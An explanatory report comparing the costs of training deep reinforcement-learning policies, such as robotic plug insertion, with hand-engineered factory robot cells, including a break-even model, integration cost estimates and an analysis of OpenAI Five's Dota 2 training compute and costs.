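# The training cost of deep reinforcement-learning agents, and whether training for each task pays in factories and warehouses

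## How task training and engineered automation are compared

Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns a task by trial and error. The network chooses actions and receives a numerical reward when they work, and a training program adjusts it to make rewarded actions more likely. The method became widely known through programs that beat the world champions at Go in 2016 and at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. The Dota program trained for ten months on thousands of graphics processors.

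Factories and warehouses mostly rely on hand-engineered automation, in which engineers design and program a machine's motions, fixtures and rules for a particular product. This work is expensive, and engineers must repeat part of it when the product changes. *A reconfigurable robot workcell for quick set-up of assembly processes* (Gašpar, Deniša and Ude, 2020) reports that for decades only high production volumes justified the investment, which excluded the small batches common in small and medium-sized firms. With per-task training, a possible alternative, a firm trains or retrains a network for one job, such as inserting one type of connector, and avoids some of the engineering. Whether this also saves money depends on the cost of the training and how often the job changes.

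### A robot learns to insert a plug

*SHaRe-RL* (Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) trained a small industrial arm to push a connector module into its socket. The clearance, or gap between a part and its hole, was 0.2 to 0.4 mm, and the module had to snap into place.

Ten times a second, the control program receives an *observation*, which consists of a small colour picture from a camera on the robot's wrist and the latest readings of the gripper's position, speed and contact forces. It then outputs an *action*, which here is a speed in each of two horizontal directions and a turning speed about the plug's axis. The *policy* is the trained network that turns the observation into the action. One attempt at the task is a *trial* ("episode" in the technical literature). It lasts at most nine seconds, or 90 actions, and starts from a deliberately scattered position, typically some millimetres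 and degrees off and shifted a further 2 cm to one side. The *reward* is 1 if the plug is in and 0 otherwise, as classified by a separate network trained on 20 examples of success and 20 of failure. Some tasks allow a simpler signal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs* (Schoettler, Nair and colleagues, 2019) gave a reward of 1 when a USB plug made a live electrical connection.

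A reward that comes only at the end leaves open which of the earlier actions deserved it. A common solution is to estimate a value Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. Correct values satisfy the equation

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

where E is the average over possible outcomes, r the immediate reward, s′ the situation that follows, and a′ the best action available there. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The training program takes recorded steps and moves its estimates toward this equality. A success therefore raises the value of the last action, then of the one before it, and so on back to the start of the trial, while the policy shifts toward actions of higher value. The program can reuse old recordings many times, which matters when every new one costs robot time.

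After three hours of trial and error alone, a standard deep RL method succeeded with the plug in 5% of test trials, no better than random motion. For the version that succeeded in 20 of 20 trials, an operator recorded 20 demonstrations with a hand controller and took over when the robot got stuck. Engineers also wrote a fixed sequence for the approach, the coarse alignment and the return to the start, so the robot had to learn only the fine alignment. Success fell to 65% without the engineered sequence, to 45% without the operator's corrections, and to 35% without either corrections or demonstrations. A cell trained this way still requires engineering, and the economic comparison depends on how much of it each new task needs.

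### Where the experience comes from

The plug policy learned on the real robot, whereas game programs usually learn by self-play, in which the agent plays against copies of itself. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), the policy played its latest version in 80% of games and older versions in the rest, so its opponents improved as it did and nobody had to supply examples. Inserting a plug involves no opponent, and most factory jobs offer no equivalent of one.

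For industry, simulation is the more useful substitute. In *InsertAnything*, Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained insertion policies entirely in a physics simulator, then ran them on a real arm (simulation-to-real transfer). Because no simulator matches the real world exactly, they randomly varied friction, arm stiffness and sensor errors between trials, which kept the policy from depending on one set of values. At a clearance of 0.02 mm, the real arm inserted round and hexagonal pegs in 20 of 20 trials each, triangular pegs in 17 of 20 and L-shaped pegs in 18 of 20.

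Voigt and Haddadin (2026), in *Models Matter*, doubt that this carries over to real components. They argue that contact simulators treat parts as rigid bodies and so miss the deformation, elasticity and uneven friction that determine whether a real connector goes in. Ma and colleagues partly answer this objection with a single policy, trained only on a simulated hexagonal peg, that succeeded in 95.0% of trials across eight real tasks that were new to it. The transfer is impressive, but a 5% failure rate is far too high for most production lines.

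Practice on the real robot avoids the mismatch, at the price of time, wear and supervision.

Two related methods start from human examples. Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded demonstrations, without any reward. Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues (2026) report in *LeRobot* that one popular model of this kind can work well with as few as 50 demonstrations but needs retraining whenever conditions change. A vision-language-action model is a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motions. Users typically adapt it to their own job with further demonstrations.

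### What each side costs

Both approaches incur costs under the same headings, though in very different proportions.

| Cost | Training for the task | Hand engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Simulation and network updates | Design and programming software |
| Robot hours | Practice trials | Programming and tuning on the cell |
| Human hours | Demonstrations, corrections, resets, reward design | Design of motions, fixtures and search routines |
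| Damaged parts | Wear and breakage during practice | Breakage during tuning |
| Validation | Test trials of a network whose rules nobody can read | Test runs of a known program |
| Hardware and integration | Robot, gripper, sensors, safety equipment, connection to the line | The same, often with more special fixtures |
| Each changeover | New demonstrations and training, unless the old policy still works | New programs, fixtures and tuning |
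| Failures in production | Retries, scrap, stoppages | Retries, scrap, stoppages |

Computing can be almost free for a single insertion task, although it gets the most attention because of the game projects. Stranghöner and colleagues used one consumer graphics card for three hours. That would cost about $1.50 at the $0.51 per hour that *SUN* (2026), a study of automatically generated robot demonstrations, assumes for a more powerful card. The same study prices a person steering a robot at $7.25 an hour, and an engineer costs several times that. Human work is therefore likely to cost far more than computing in any small project of this sort.

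The work of training for a task can also be substantial when the method starts from a pretrained model. At a Siemens factory, Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues adapted a vision-language-action model to put an accessory bag into a box (*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*, 2026). They recorded about 900 demonstrations in a laboratory copy of the cell and another 2,535, lasting about ten hours, in the factory. They reviewed the factory recordings by hand, and the final success rate still fell short of their expectations.

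Failed attempts take up a disproportionate share of robot time. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) kept records for a home-built arm that moved a cube into a tray and back out. A successful attempt took 18 to 40 seconds, while a failed one could run to the time limit of about 48. In the first session, failed attempts used 242 of the 434 seconds in which a policy controlled the arm. These policies already worked much of the time. A policy at the start of training fails on nearly every trial, so failures would take up an even larger share of its time.

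Training also wears out or breaks parts. Schoettler and colleagues periodically replaced their USB connector because wear made it smoother and easier to insert, which would have made the results look better than they should. Voigt and Haddadin report that policies without built-in knowledge of contact forces repeatedly destroyed components. To prevent such damage, Stranghöner and colleagues used a force limit that allowed up to 30 newtons in free space but settled at 5 newtons after contact.

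The number of trials needed to validate a policy is easy to underestimate. A policy that fails 14% of the time would still succeed in 20 out of 20 trials about once in twenty attempts. As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or a little over eight hours at ten seconds each. In *Robust Multi-Modal Policies for Industrial Assembly via Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, Luo, Sushkov and colleagues (2021) ran more trials than most, with 27 failures in 13,096 trials on three connector types. They named 99.999% success as a goal for later work, which would take about 300,000 consecutive successes to demonstrate, or five weeks of continuous insertion. The test conditions matter as much as the number of trials. One of Telrandhe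 and Sharma's policies succeeded in 10 of 10 separate trials, then in only 28 of 47 when the robot worked in a continuous loop.

Both approaches involve hardware and integration costs. A trained policy still needs a robot, a gripper, safety equipment and a link to the machines before and after it. It often also needs a system integrator, a firm that turns a robot into a working production cell. Companies interviewed for *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2020) counted integrators' fees and the time needed to bring a line up to speed among the main costs in deciding whether to automate. Training does little to reduce either. According to the survey *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), researchers also complain that industry lacks common standards for connecting advanced robot software to existing systems.

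Any saving from training should appear at changeover, when a factory switches a line from one product or variant to another. Luo and colleagues tested this by hiring two outside robotics vendors to solve the same connector tasks as their trained system. The vendors' robots pressed the plug lightly against the board and searched in a spiral until it dropped in, and the vendors had to tune the parameters for each connector type. The trained system needed a new target position and a few demonstrations, and it tolerated larger misalignments. This is good evidence that training can replace some of the engineering for each variant. It does not show how much money that would save, because Luo and colleagues describe the vendors' work only as "a fair amount of time and effort".

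### The break-even formula

These costs fit into one sum:

Total cost = upfront cost + (number of changeovers × cost per changeover) + (units × running cost per unit)

The running cost per unit includes the failure rate multiplied by the cost per failure. It also depends on cycle time, the time a station takes to finish one unit, because a slower station spreads the cost of its labour and floor space over fewer units. The cost per changeover includes the production lost while the line is stopped. The break-even point is the number of units or changeovers after which the option with the higher upfront cost becomes cheaper overall.

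Suppose an engineered cell costs $150,000 to set up and $15,000 per changeover, while a trained cell costs $200,000 to set up and $3,000 per changeover. Running costs are equal at first. The trained cell costs $50,000 more to set up but saves $12,000 with each changeover. After four changeovers it is still more expensive, at $212,000 against $210,000. After the fifth it is cheaper, at $215,000 against $225,000.

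Suppose the trained cell fails on an additional 1% of its units, at $5 per failure, and 100,000 units are made after each changeover. The extra failures cost $5,000 per changeover and cut the saving from $12,000 to $7,000. The trained cell then becomes cheaper only from the eighth changeover, at $264,000 against $270,000. Adding an equal production run before the first changeover does not change that result. If the difference in failures reaches 2.4%, the saving disappears, and the trained cell never becomes cheaper, however often the product changes.

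Run length has the same effect. With 240,000 units per changeover, a 1% difference is enough to cancel the saving. The longer the run, the more a cell's failure rate matters relative to the cost of switching it to a new product. The formula gives a monetary value to flexibility, which one company in *The State of Industrial Robotics* called inherently difficult to quantify and therefore hard to include in a profitability analysis. The formula leaves out interest and treats each cell as a separate purchase. A firm that can run one trained policy on ten identical cells cuts the training cost per cell to a tenth, which could change the break-even point substantially.

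Applying the formula to a real case requires knowing what the training cost and how well the trained policy handles change. Experiments usually provide at least some of the cost information. It is harder to determine how well a policy handles change, because it may keep working on a new variant, work slightly worse, or fail outright. Stranghöner and colleagues ran their plug policy, without retraining, on two connector variants it had not encountered in training, and found that success held up but cycle times increased. Ma and colleagues measured the effect more systematically in simulation. Their policies succeeded in 93.8% of trials under the training conditions, in 92.4% when only the clearance changed, and in 70.6% when the shape of the hole changed.

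At the hypothetical prices above, the drop in success rate for a new shape would add $116,000 in failure costs over 100,000 units, and the small drop for a new clearance would add $7,000. Retraining for $3,000 would cost less in both cases, provided that it restored the original success rate.

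## The engineered robot cell: what it costs to build and to change

The prices in the break-even example were assumptions, and reliable figures to replace them are scarce. *Knowledge-based cost-benefit analysis of robotics for SME-like manufacturing* (2019) explains that robot cells are special machinery and that the component maker, the integrator and the user each hold only part of the cost information. Much of the public cost data comes from companies that sell or install robots. Academic studies, interviews with manufacturers and government surveys provide a partial check on it.

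### From the order to the first good part

The table uses price ranges and cost shares from *Industrial Robot Integration*, a guide by an engineering consultancy, to show what an engineered cell might cost for a job like the plug insertion described earlier. These are one firm's estimates, not survey results.

| Item | Typical price | Share of cell cost |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm and controller | $35,000–90,000 | 25–35% |
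| Gripper or other tool | $8,000–45,000 | 10–20% |
| Fixtures and part feeding | $10,000–50,000 | 10–20% |
| Safety equipment | $7,000–35,000 | 8–15% |
| Controls and connection to the line | $12,000–40,000 | 10–15% |
| Installation and commissioning | $18,000–60,000 | 15–20% |
| Sum of the rows | $90,000–320,000 | |

The buyer first chooses an arm, mainly by the weight it must lift and the distance it must reach. *Life Cycle Cost Estimation of Robot Systems* (Zwicker, Hammerstingl and colleagues, 2016) compared six-axis arms from one manufacturer and found that the price rose roughly in a straight line with reach. In the first half of 2022, North American manufacturers spent $1.249 billion on 23,903 robots, or about $52,000 each, according to trade-association figures in ASSEMBLY's *China Overtakes US in Robot Density*.

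The arm is sold without a gripper. Buyers will probably need a custom-built one, according to *The Real Cost of Robotics*. If the same arm must also drive screws, it needs a tool changer, which costs about 30% of the arm's price.

The plug and its socket must then be in the same place every time. A fixture, which is a shaped holder, clamps the housing in one position, and a bowl feeder shakes loose plugs along a track until each one arrives the same way up. The consultancy lists bowl feeders and cameras as the usual unexpected costs.

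Safety equipment is typically a fence with a locked gate, or scanners that stop the robot when someone comes near. Collaborative robots limit their speed and force so that people can work beside them, but the integrator still has to certify the whole application, including the tool and the parts. One electronics manufacturer in *The State of Industrial Robotics* used collaborative arms almost exclusively but still put them behind Plexiglas, because the parts they handled had sharp edges.

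A technician programs the motions, usually with a teach pendant, a handheld controller with a screen and buttons. The technician steers the arm to a point above the plug, stores that position as a *waypoint*, and does the same for the grasp, the lift, the approach to the socket and the final push. The technician then sets a speed and a type of path for each waypoint and adds commands to close the gripper or wait for a signal that a housing is in place. A separate industrial computer coordinates the robot with the feeder, the safety equipment and the neighbouring machines.

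During commissioning, the integrator runs the cell with real parts and adjusts it until it meets the agreed cycle time and reject rate. Debugging takes up most of this stage. Manufacturers interviewed for MIT's *The State of Industrial Robotics* said they often went through long ramp-up periods, repeatedly adjusting the line with the integrator before it worked properly.

Even this list is incomplete. *Guidelines for accurate budgeting for industrial robot systems* (Soska, 2010) gives buyers nine worksheets, which also cover manuals, staff training, spare parts, freight and a reserve for overruns.

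### How many times the price of the robot

A common rule of thumb is that a finished cell costs several times as much as the bare robot. Zane Michael, a director at the robot maker Yaskawa Motoman, is often cited for it, but his estimate appears in two versions. Inbolt's *What are Integration Costs?* quotes him as saying that a complete package, ready to make parts, costs four to six times the robot's price. *Time and Money*, an Engineering.com article, gives four to six times as the cost of integration alone, which brings the whole cell to five to seven times the robot's price. For a $25,000 arm, the first version gives a total of $100,000 to $150,000 and the second $125,000 to $175,000. Yaskawa's own ready-made welding cell cost about $150,000, which is compatible with both.

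Other estimates are similar or lower, putting the whole system at about three to six times the price of the robot. A large robot maker told the MIT interviewers that integration costs four to five times as much as the robot, which makes the total five to six times the robot's price. Soska cites studies in which the robot is about 25% of the total cost, so the system costs four times as much as the robot. In one of his examples, an aerospace company paid $400,000 for a system built around a $100,000 robot. The consultancy's estimate that the arm makes up 25–35% of the total implies a multiple of about three to four.

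Part of the spread probably comes from the price of the arm. A cheaper arm does not reduce the cost of guarding, fixtures and engineering hours. If those cost $100,000, a cell with a $25,000 arm costs five times as much as the arm, while a cell with an $80,000 arm costs 2.25 times as much. The rule is therefore a poor way to estimate the cost of a particular cell, though it is a useful reminder to budget for more than the arm.

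Cells for common jobs can be much cheaper, because the supplier spreads the engineering cost over many customers. *Time and Money* gives a list price of $60,000 for a basic welding cell from Lincoln Electric. Such a cell can start production within days if the buyer's job is generic enough.

The purchase is also only part of the lifetime cost. *SMErobotics* (Perzylo, Rickert and colleagues, 2019) reproduces an estimate for a cell that a person and a robot share, with investment at 27.7% of the total cost of ownership and operation at 63.4%. *Robot price*, from the online automation marketplace HowToRobot, puts typical running costs at 10–12% of the initial equipment cost per year, which is less than the purchase price over seven years. The two figures probably cover different costs. HowToRobot counts items such as electricity, spare parts and maintenance, whereas *SMErobotics* also mentions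 training and outside programmers as operating costs.

### What the money buys

For this money a manufacturer gets a machine that repeats the same motion at the same speed for years. Robot makers told the MIT interviewers that they aim for at least 16,000 hours of operation and that some products last 80,000. A carmaker expected an installed robot to run around the clock for at least seven years, or about 61,000 hours. Car-body welding suits such machines well, and carmakers automated it long ago.

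Failures are also comparatively easy to diagnose. The program is the same for every unit, so a failure usually has a physical cause, such as a missing part or a worn gripper finger. An engineer can add a sensor to detect that fault and a rule that stops the machine when it occurs.

Perzylo and colleagues describe a robot cell for assembling hydraulic valves, a job with 228 variants and very small tolerances. The robot used a force-controlled insertion routine that engineers could adapt to different parts, and it produced fewer rejects than manual assembly. But the customer needed a cycle time of five minutes to make the cell pay, and the robot took 15 to 20 because it spent so long preparing loose parts, changing tools and clamping components. Adding dedicated screwdrivers and feeders brought the cycle time below five minutes. Engineered hardware was the right choice here, even for a product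 with hundreds of variants. A better insertion policy would have done little to reduce the delays, since most of them arose before or after the insertion.

### Why the cell adapts badly

A conventional robot measures the angles of its own joints very accurately and corrects them many times a second, but it usually measures little else. If a housing sits 2 mm to the left of its taught position, the arm still moves to the taught position. Engineers therefore remove such variation beforehand. According to Perzylo and colleagues, they calibrate robots to less than 1 mm and typically bolt them to the ground, at considerable engineering cost.

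Cameras and force sensors can relax these requirements, but they cause problems of their own. One manufacturer told the MIT interviewers about a vision system that broke down after small changes to the parts and could also fail after minor changes in factory lighting. Those interviews date from 2020 or earlier, and vision software has improved since, so the complaint is weaker evidence about a cell ordered today.

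A robot cell was the wrong choice for Boeing's 777 line. The company began planning the system in 2013 and had it in production by the end of 2015. Robots worked in pairs, one inside and one outside upright fuselage panels, to drill holes and install about 50,000 fasteners that mechanics had installed by hand. Boeing struggled to keep the paired robots synchronized. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing ditched the robots on its 777 line* (2019), overtime rose, and workers had to finish some jobs after the aircraft left the factory.

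In 2019 Boeing replaced the robots on the forward and aft fuselage sections with a simpler system. Mechanics attach flexible rails to the fuselage, drills travel along the rails and make the holes, and the mechanics insert the fasteners themselves. Boeing's *777 Quality Information* reports better quality and reliability and less manual work than with the robots. Boeing had also switched to easier fasteners in some places, which may explain some of the improvement. It kept robots for the middle section of the fuselage and for parts of the 777X wing.

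Boeing's mistake was therefore to automate too much. Drilling was suitable for automation, but installing fasteners from both sides of a large panel was not, at least with the robots available. Soska had advised buyers nine years earlier to leave a job to people if automating it would require expensive machine intelligence. HowToRobot similarly suggests that automating 50–75% of a process often gives a better return than automating all of it.

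### What a changeover costs

In tests by Perzylo and colleagues, programming or reprogramming a robot took between 5 and 200 minutes. Using a teach pendant, a robotics expert took 48 minutes to program a new gearbox assembly, 23 minutes to adapt it to new part positions, and 5 minutes to change the order of the steps. A worker at a small firm took 200 minutes to program 13 welds on a steel workpiece, including 117 minutes for rough positioning without collisions and 50 for correcting the results. One person performed each task, and the 200 minutes exclude making or adjusting the fixture.

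At an assumed rate of $150 an hour, the gearbox program would cost $120 and the welding program $500. If the new product also needed a completely new gripper, fixtures and feeders, those would cost $18,000 to $95,000 at the consultancy's prices. Many changes need only some of this hardware, so the $15,000 in the earlier example is plausible for a change that involves new hardware but much too high for one that only moves a few waypoints. Inbolt, which sells a vision system as an alternative to fixtures, is probably exaggerating when it says that any slight change to a workpiece means redoing the fixtures entirely.

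A firm without its own programmers also has to wait for the integrator, and its line may stand still in the meantime. Stackpole's *How companies can pursue 'positive-sum automation'* describes a medium-sized manufacturer in Ohio that bought a collaborative robot to add a shift. Consultants set the robot up, but nobody on the staff could program it, and it ended up idle. An electronics company in the MIT interviews avoided this dependence by learning to do its own integration. It considered the knowledge worth the early mistakes and slow work.

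Zwicker and colleagues write that the initial investment in a robot system is much higher than the cost of later changes, so the investment becomes more economical over the years. The carmaker in the MIT interviews nevertheless found it cheaper in many cases to dispose of all the robots on a line when the line closed, although in theory a robot should be a good purchase for a firm whose products change. This makes sense given the cost shares above, because reusing an arm saves at most a quarter to a third of the price of the next cell, and the firm still has to pay for most of the integration again.

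### Why small-batch plants automate less

The 200 minutes of weld programming add 12 seconds per piece in a batch of 1,000 and 20 minutes per piece in a batch of ten. Likewise, a $200,000 cell costs ten cents per unit over two million units and $10 per unit over 20,000. One manufacturer of tools and appliances told the MIT interviewers that automation made sense only for large production volumes, because integration and ramp-up took so long.

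Large US manufacturing plants are much more likely to have robots than small ones. In 2022, 6.4% of all plants had robots, according to an analysis of census data in The Body Problem's *The Robots Nobody Bought*. The share was 1.6% among plants with five workers or fewer and 41% among those with at least 1,000. The Census Bureau's *Manufacturing Industrial Robotic Equipment* (2025) describes the data as experimental, with a response rate of 60%, but survey error is unlikely to explain such a large gap. An earlier federal survey of companies in all sectors, NCSES's *Use of robotics as a production technology for goods and services*, found that 1.2% of companies with one to four employees used robots in 2016–18, compared with 10.4% of those with 250 to 499.

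Perzylo and colleagues cite an average of six robots per 10,000 employees in small and medium-sized manufacturers across Japan, the United States, South Korea and Germany, compared with 246 in manufacturing as a whole and 1,225 in the car industry.

None of these figures measures batch size, and small firms also have fewer engineers and less capital than large ones. Brynjolfsson, Buffington and colleagues (2023) found in *The Characteristics and Geographic Distribution of Robot Hubs in U.S. Manufacturing Establishments* that robot adoption was much more strongly related to a plant's size than to its age. A 2015 survey of 825 chief executives of small and medium-sized Danish manufacturers, summarized by Perzylo and colleagues, gives more direct evidence on volume. Of those surveyed, 41% considered their production volume too low for automation, and 56% thought that robots could not be used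 in their business at all. Low volume is therefore an important obstacle, but clearly not the only one.

Buyers' demand for quick returns makes the problem worse. According to Selby's *Looking beyond the purchase price* (2024), British buyers typically expect an investment in automation to pay for itself in under two years, and EU buyers in three to five. A $150,000 cell must save more than $75,000 a year to meet the British limit, but only $30,000 a year to pay for itself in five years. A short limit also excludes most of the later product changes that would justify paying extra for flexibility.

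Robot makers expect collaborative robots to narrow the gap. In an editorial for *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025), the yearbook of the International Federation of Robotics, the head of FANUC Europe argues that these robots appeal to small firms because they are easy to use and take up little space. They make programming and fencing cheaper in some cases, but several companies in the MIT interviews described collaborative robotics as "slow-motion robotics", and a longer cycle time raises the cost of each unit.

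### Which costs a learned policy could remove

The comparison by Luo and colleagues suggested that training could replace part of the programming for each variant. Training could also make some precise fixtures unnecessary. The plug policy described earlier still worked when starting positions were 2 cm off, so a looser, cheaper holder might have been enough.

Most of the other costs would remain. Plugs still have to arrive within the robot's reach, and the integrator still has to guard and certify the cell, because sharp parts and a moving arm are dangerous however the software produces the motion.

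The consultancy's cost shares allow a rough upper estimate of what training could save. If training halved the cost of fixtures and feeding and the cost of installation and commissioning, it would save about 12–20% of the cell's cost, or $19,000 to $30,000 on a $150,000 cell. Demonstrations, robot time and validation would use up some of that. The possible saving at a changeover is proportionally larger, because the firm already owns the arm and the guarding, and most of what it has to pay for again is programming and fixtures.

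Training also has to compete with better conventional software. Perzylo and colleagues developed software that works out the robot's motions after the user selects parts and weld seams on a 3D model. It cut the programming time for the gearbox from 48 minutes to 8. For the 13 welds, the worker from the small firm needed 10 minutes instead of 200, plus 4.5 minutes for a 3D sensor to locate the workpiece, which replaced precise fixturing. These were small tests, and welding does not involve the contact forces that make a tight insertion difficult. For jobs that a 3D model describes well, though, a trained policy has to beat a changeover that takes about 15 minutes and requires no practice trials or network validation.

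## OpenAI Five and the Go programs: what game-playing agents cost to train

OpenAI Five, the program that beat the world champions at Dota 2 in April 2019, is a common example of how expensive deep RL can be. Its computing bill would be much lower at more recent prices, and most of it would go to running the game rather than training the network. The board game Go has a longer price history because several groups trained strong programs for it between 2017 and 2026, at falling cost.

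### Training a team to play Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero. OpenAI Five chose an action on every fourth frame, or about 20,000 times in a 45-minute game, compared with at most 90 times in one attempt at the plug task. At each step the policy received about 16,000 numbers describing what a human player could see, such as the positions and health of nearby units. It then chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions, depending on the hero. Five copies of one network with 159 million parameters (adjustable numbers) controlled the five heroes.

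Engineers wrote fixed rules for which items OpenAI Five's heroes bought and for controlling the courier that delivers them. Besides rewarding wins, the team used its own knowledge of the game to choose smaller rewards, such as those for collecting resources and killing enemy heroes. The team also simplified the game by limiting OpenAI Five to 17 of the 117 heroes and removing items that let a player control several units at once.

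Berner and colleagues describe a training system in which three large pools of machines worked in a loop:

1. Game servers, running on ordinary processor cores, played thousands of games at about half normal speed.
2. A pool of graphics processors (GPUs) received the observations from these games, ran the policy and sent back actions.
3. After every 256 actions, or 34 seconds of play, each server sent its recording to a second pool of GPUs, the optimizers. These calculated how to adjust the network and published a new version about once a minute.

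The training method was *proximal policy optimization* rather than the Q-value method explained earlier. The network predicts how much reward to expect from the current situation. Training makes an action more likely if it leads to more reward than predicted, and less likely if it leads to less. A limit on the size of each update keeps one unusual batch of games from making the policy much worse.

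In June 2018, The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) reported a system of 256 GPUs and 128,000 processor cores. The main training run, which started at the end of that month, used 480 to 1,536 GPUs for optimization, a similar number for choosing actions, and 80,000 to 172,800 cores to run the game. The run included 180 days of training spread over ten months, because the team often had to restart it or go back to an earlier version. OpenAI's announcement of the win (2019) put the total experience at about 45,000 years of play.

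OpenAI Five became very strong at the simplified game. It lost both of its games at the main Dota tournament in August 2018, but in April 2019 it beat the champions, Team OG, by two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 games that people abandoned, usually because they were losing.

DeepMind had a similar budget for AlphaStar, which learned the strategy game StarCraft II at about the same time. Its developers trained a league of agents, some specifically to beat certain others, and also used records of human games. Berner and colleagues judged that the scale of AlphaStar's training matched or slightly exceeded that of OpenAI Five.

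### From operations to dollars

By the match against OG, the run had used 770 petaflop/s-days of computing, give or take 50. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second sustained for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations, so the total is

770 × 8.64 × 10^19 ≈ 6.7 × 10^22 operations.

Repeating this work on one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip, would take 46,000 hours at 4 × 10^14 operations per second, about 40% of the chip's theoretical maximum. In an analysis of OpenAI's spending, the research group Epoch AI assumed that renting an H100 for training runs of about 2024 cost $1.50 to $3 per hour, with $2 as typical. At those prices the work would cost $69,000 to $139,000, or about $92,000 at the typical price. Dota's network might use less than 40% of the chip's maximum, which would raise the cost in proportion.

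The 770 petaflop/s-days, and therefore the $92,000, cover only the optimizers. In an appendix, Berner and colleagues estimate that the optimizers accounted for roughly 30% of the computing cost, the GPUs that chose the actions for another 30%, the game servers for 30%, and everything else, such as testing and coordination, for 10%. Dividing $92,000 by 0.3 gives about $310,000 for the whole run.

Even $310,000 is probably much too low, because that estimate assumes that every part of the system has become cheaper at the same rate. Training the network originally took at least two million GPU-hours (480 GPUs for 180 days), which H100s would cut to 46,000. But the game runs on ordinary processor cores, which have not improved nearly as much. Running 80,000 to 172,800 cores for 180 days takes about 350 to 750 million core-hours. At an assumed one cent per core-hour, that would cost $3.5 million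 to $7.5 million, many times the cost of the GPU time.

The same assumption gives an estimate of the original bill. If the game servers cost $3.5 million to $7.5 million and made up 30% of the total, OpenAI's computing was worth about $12 million to $25 million. OpenAI may have paid less. PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2* describes a court filing by Elon Musk's lawyers about discounted computing that Microsoft supplied for the project. All of these figures are rough. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), a study of 124 systems, warns that the true costs could be several times larger or smaller than its estimates.

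Failed runs and staff add to the cost. The 770 petaflop/s-days exclude small experiments, false starts and everything before the last complete restart. OpenAI reported 8 petaflop/s-days for an earlier program that played one against one and 11 for the five-hero version of early June 2018, so those two models added little to the total. The cost of the smaller experiments is harder to estimate. The paper on OpenAI Five has 25 authors. If ten people worked on it full time for ten months at an assumed $300,000 a year each, they would have cost $2.5 million, far more than the optimizers would cost now.

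### Surgery: keeping the network when the game changes

Dota's publisher regularly changes the game's rules, items and heroes, and the OpenAI team kept changing its own software as well. Such changes can make a trained network unusable. For example, a network that takes 16,000 numbers as input can't run if the new version of the program supplies 16,003. Developers usually restart training when this happens, but the OpenAI team developed methods, which it called *surgery*, for altering a trained network so that it fits the new game and keeps its skill.

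The simplest case is a new input. Suppose a layer of the network turns its input x into an output y = Wx, where W is a table of trained weights. The engineers add the new inputs x′ and give them weights of zero:

y = [W 0] · [x, x′] = Wx

The output is unchanged, so the program plays as well as before. If the new inputs are useful, further training moves their weights away from zero. New units inside the network start with random weights on their inputs and zero weights on their outputs, so they don't affect the rest of the network at first.

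Some changes to the network needed more judgement. In August 2018 the team doubled the size of its memory layer, which feeds its output back into itself. The engineers gave the new units small random weights, because zero weights would have left those units identical to one another forever and large random weights would have disturbed the old units. They ran tests to find how large the weights could be before the program began to play worse.

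In another operation, the OpenAI team split one of the network's outputs into two. The same output had set both where a hero walked and where it placed a ward, an item that reveals part of the map. Heroes often dropped wards in the direction they were already walking. According to OpenAI, the team made two copies of the output with the same starting weights and let training separate them.

Changes to the rules were sometimes easier. The old policy usually played well enough under a new version of Dota to adapt through further training. For riskier changes, the team introduced the new rule in a small share of games and slowly raised it to 100%. The team learned to do this after giving the network control of "buyback", a payment that immediately returns a dead hero to the game. The network used buyback badly at first, and the rest of its strategy began to adjust to games full of bad buybacks.

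The team performed more than twenty surgeries in ten months, about one every two weeks. Berner and colleagues calculate that retraining from scratch after each of the twenty largest changes, at two months each, would have taken 40 months. They call the comparison naive, since without surgery they would have made fewer changes. Surgery still had a large benefit, and it was decisive when the game moved to a new version eight days before the match against OG, too late to train a new agent.

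Surgery, the closest thing in this project to a factory changeover, sometimes failed. Every change needed engineers who understood the network, and the method could not easily remove parts that were no longer useful. The engineers later found 128 useless leftover parameters, and setting them to zero produced a version that won about 55% of games against the unaltered one.

The method also worked better for small changes than for large ones. When a new version of Dota significantly changed the hero Lich, the team removed him, which reduced the pool from 18 heroes to 17. The team also tried to expand the pool to 25. After several weeks of training, the program played the new heroes at about the level of the top 5% of players, but it was not improving fast enough to reach professional level before the match. In a separate small experiment, training with 80 heroes slowed early progress by only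 about 20%. The attempt with 25 heroes is better evidence of how much additional heroes slow training, because it measured progress near professional level, which the small experiment did not reach.

### Rerun: the price of exploration

After the match, the team trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch, using the final version of the game, the final network and a simplified schedule of training settings. Rerun took 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days of compute, about a fifth of the original amount, and won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Rerun was still improving when the team stopped training it, and it must have reached OpenAI Five's level some time earlier, so matching OpenAI Five would have taken even less compute.

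Rerun began on May 18, 2019. Berner and colleagues give its end date as June 12 in the main text and July 12 in the appendix. Only the later date fits their statement that training took two months, so the estimates here use 55 days. These estimates use the same prices as before and leave out staff, failed experiments and the 10% for testing and coordination.

| Computing at recent or assumed prices | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
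|---|---|---|
| Optimizers, at $2 per H100-hour | $92,000 | $18,000 |
| Chips that chose actions, assumed equal to the optimizers | $92,000 | $18,000 |
| Game servers, at 1 cent per core-hour | $3.5–7.5 million | $0.7 million |
| Sum | $3.6–7.6 million | $0.7 million |

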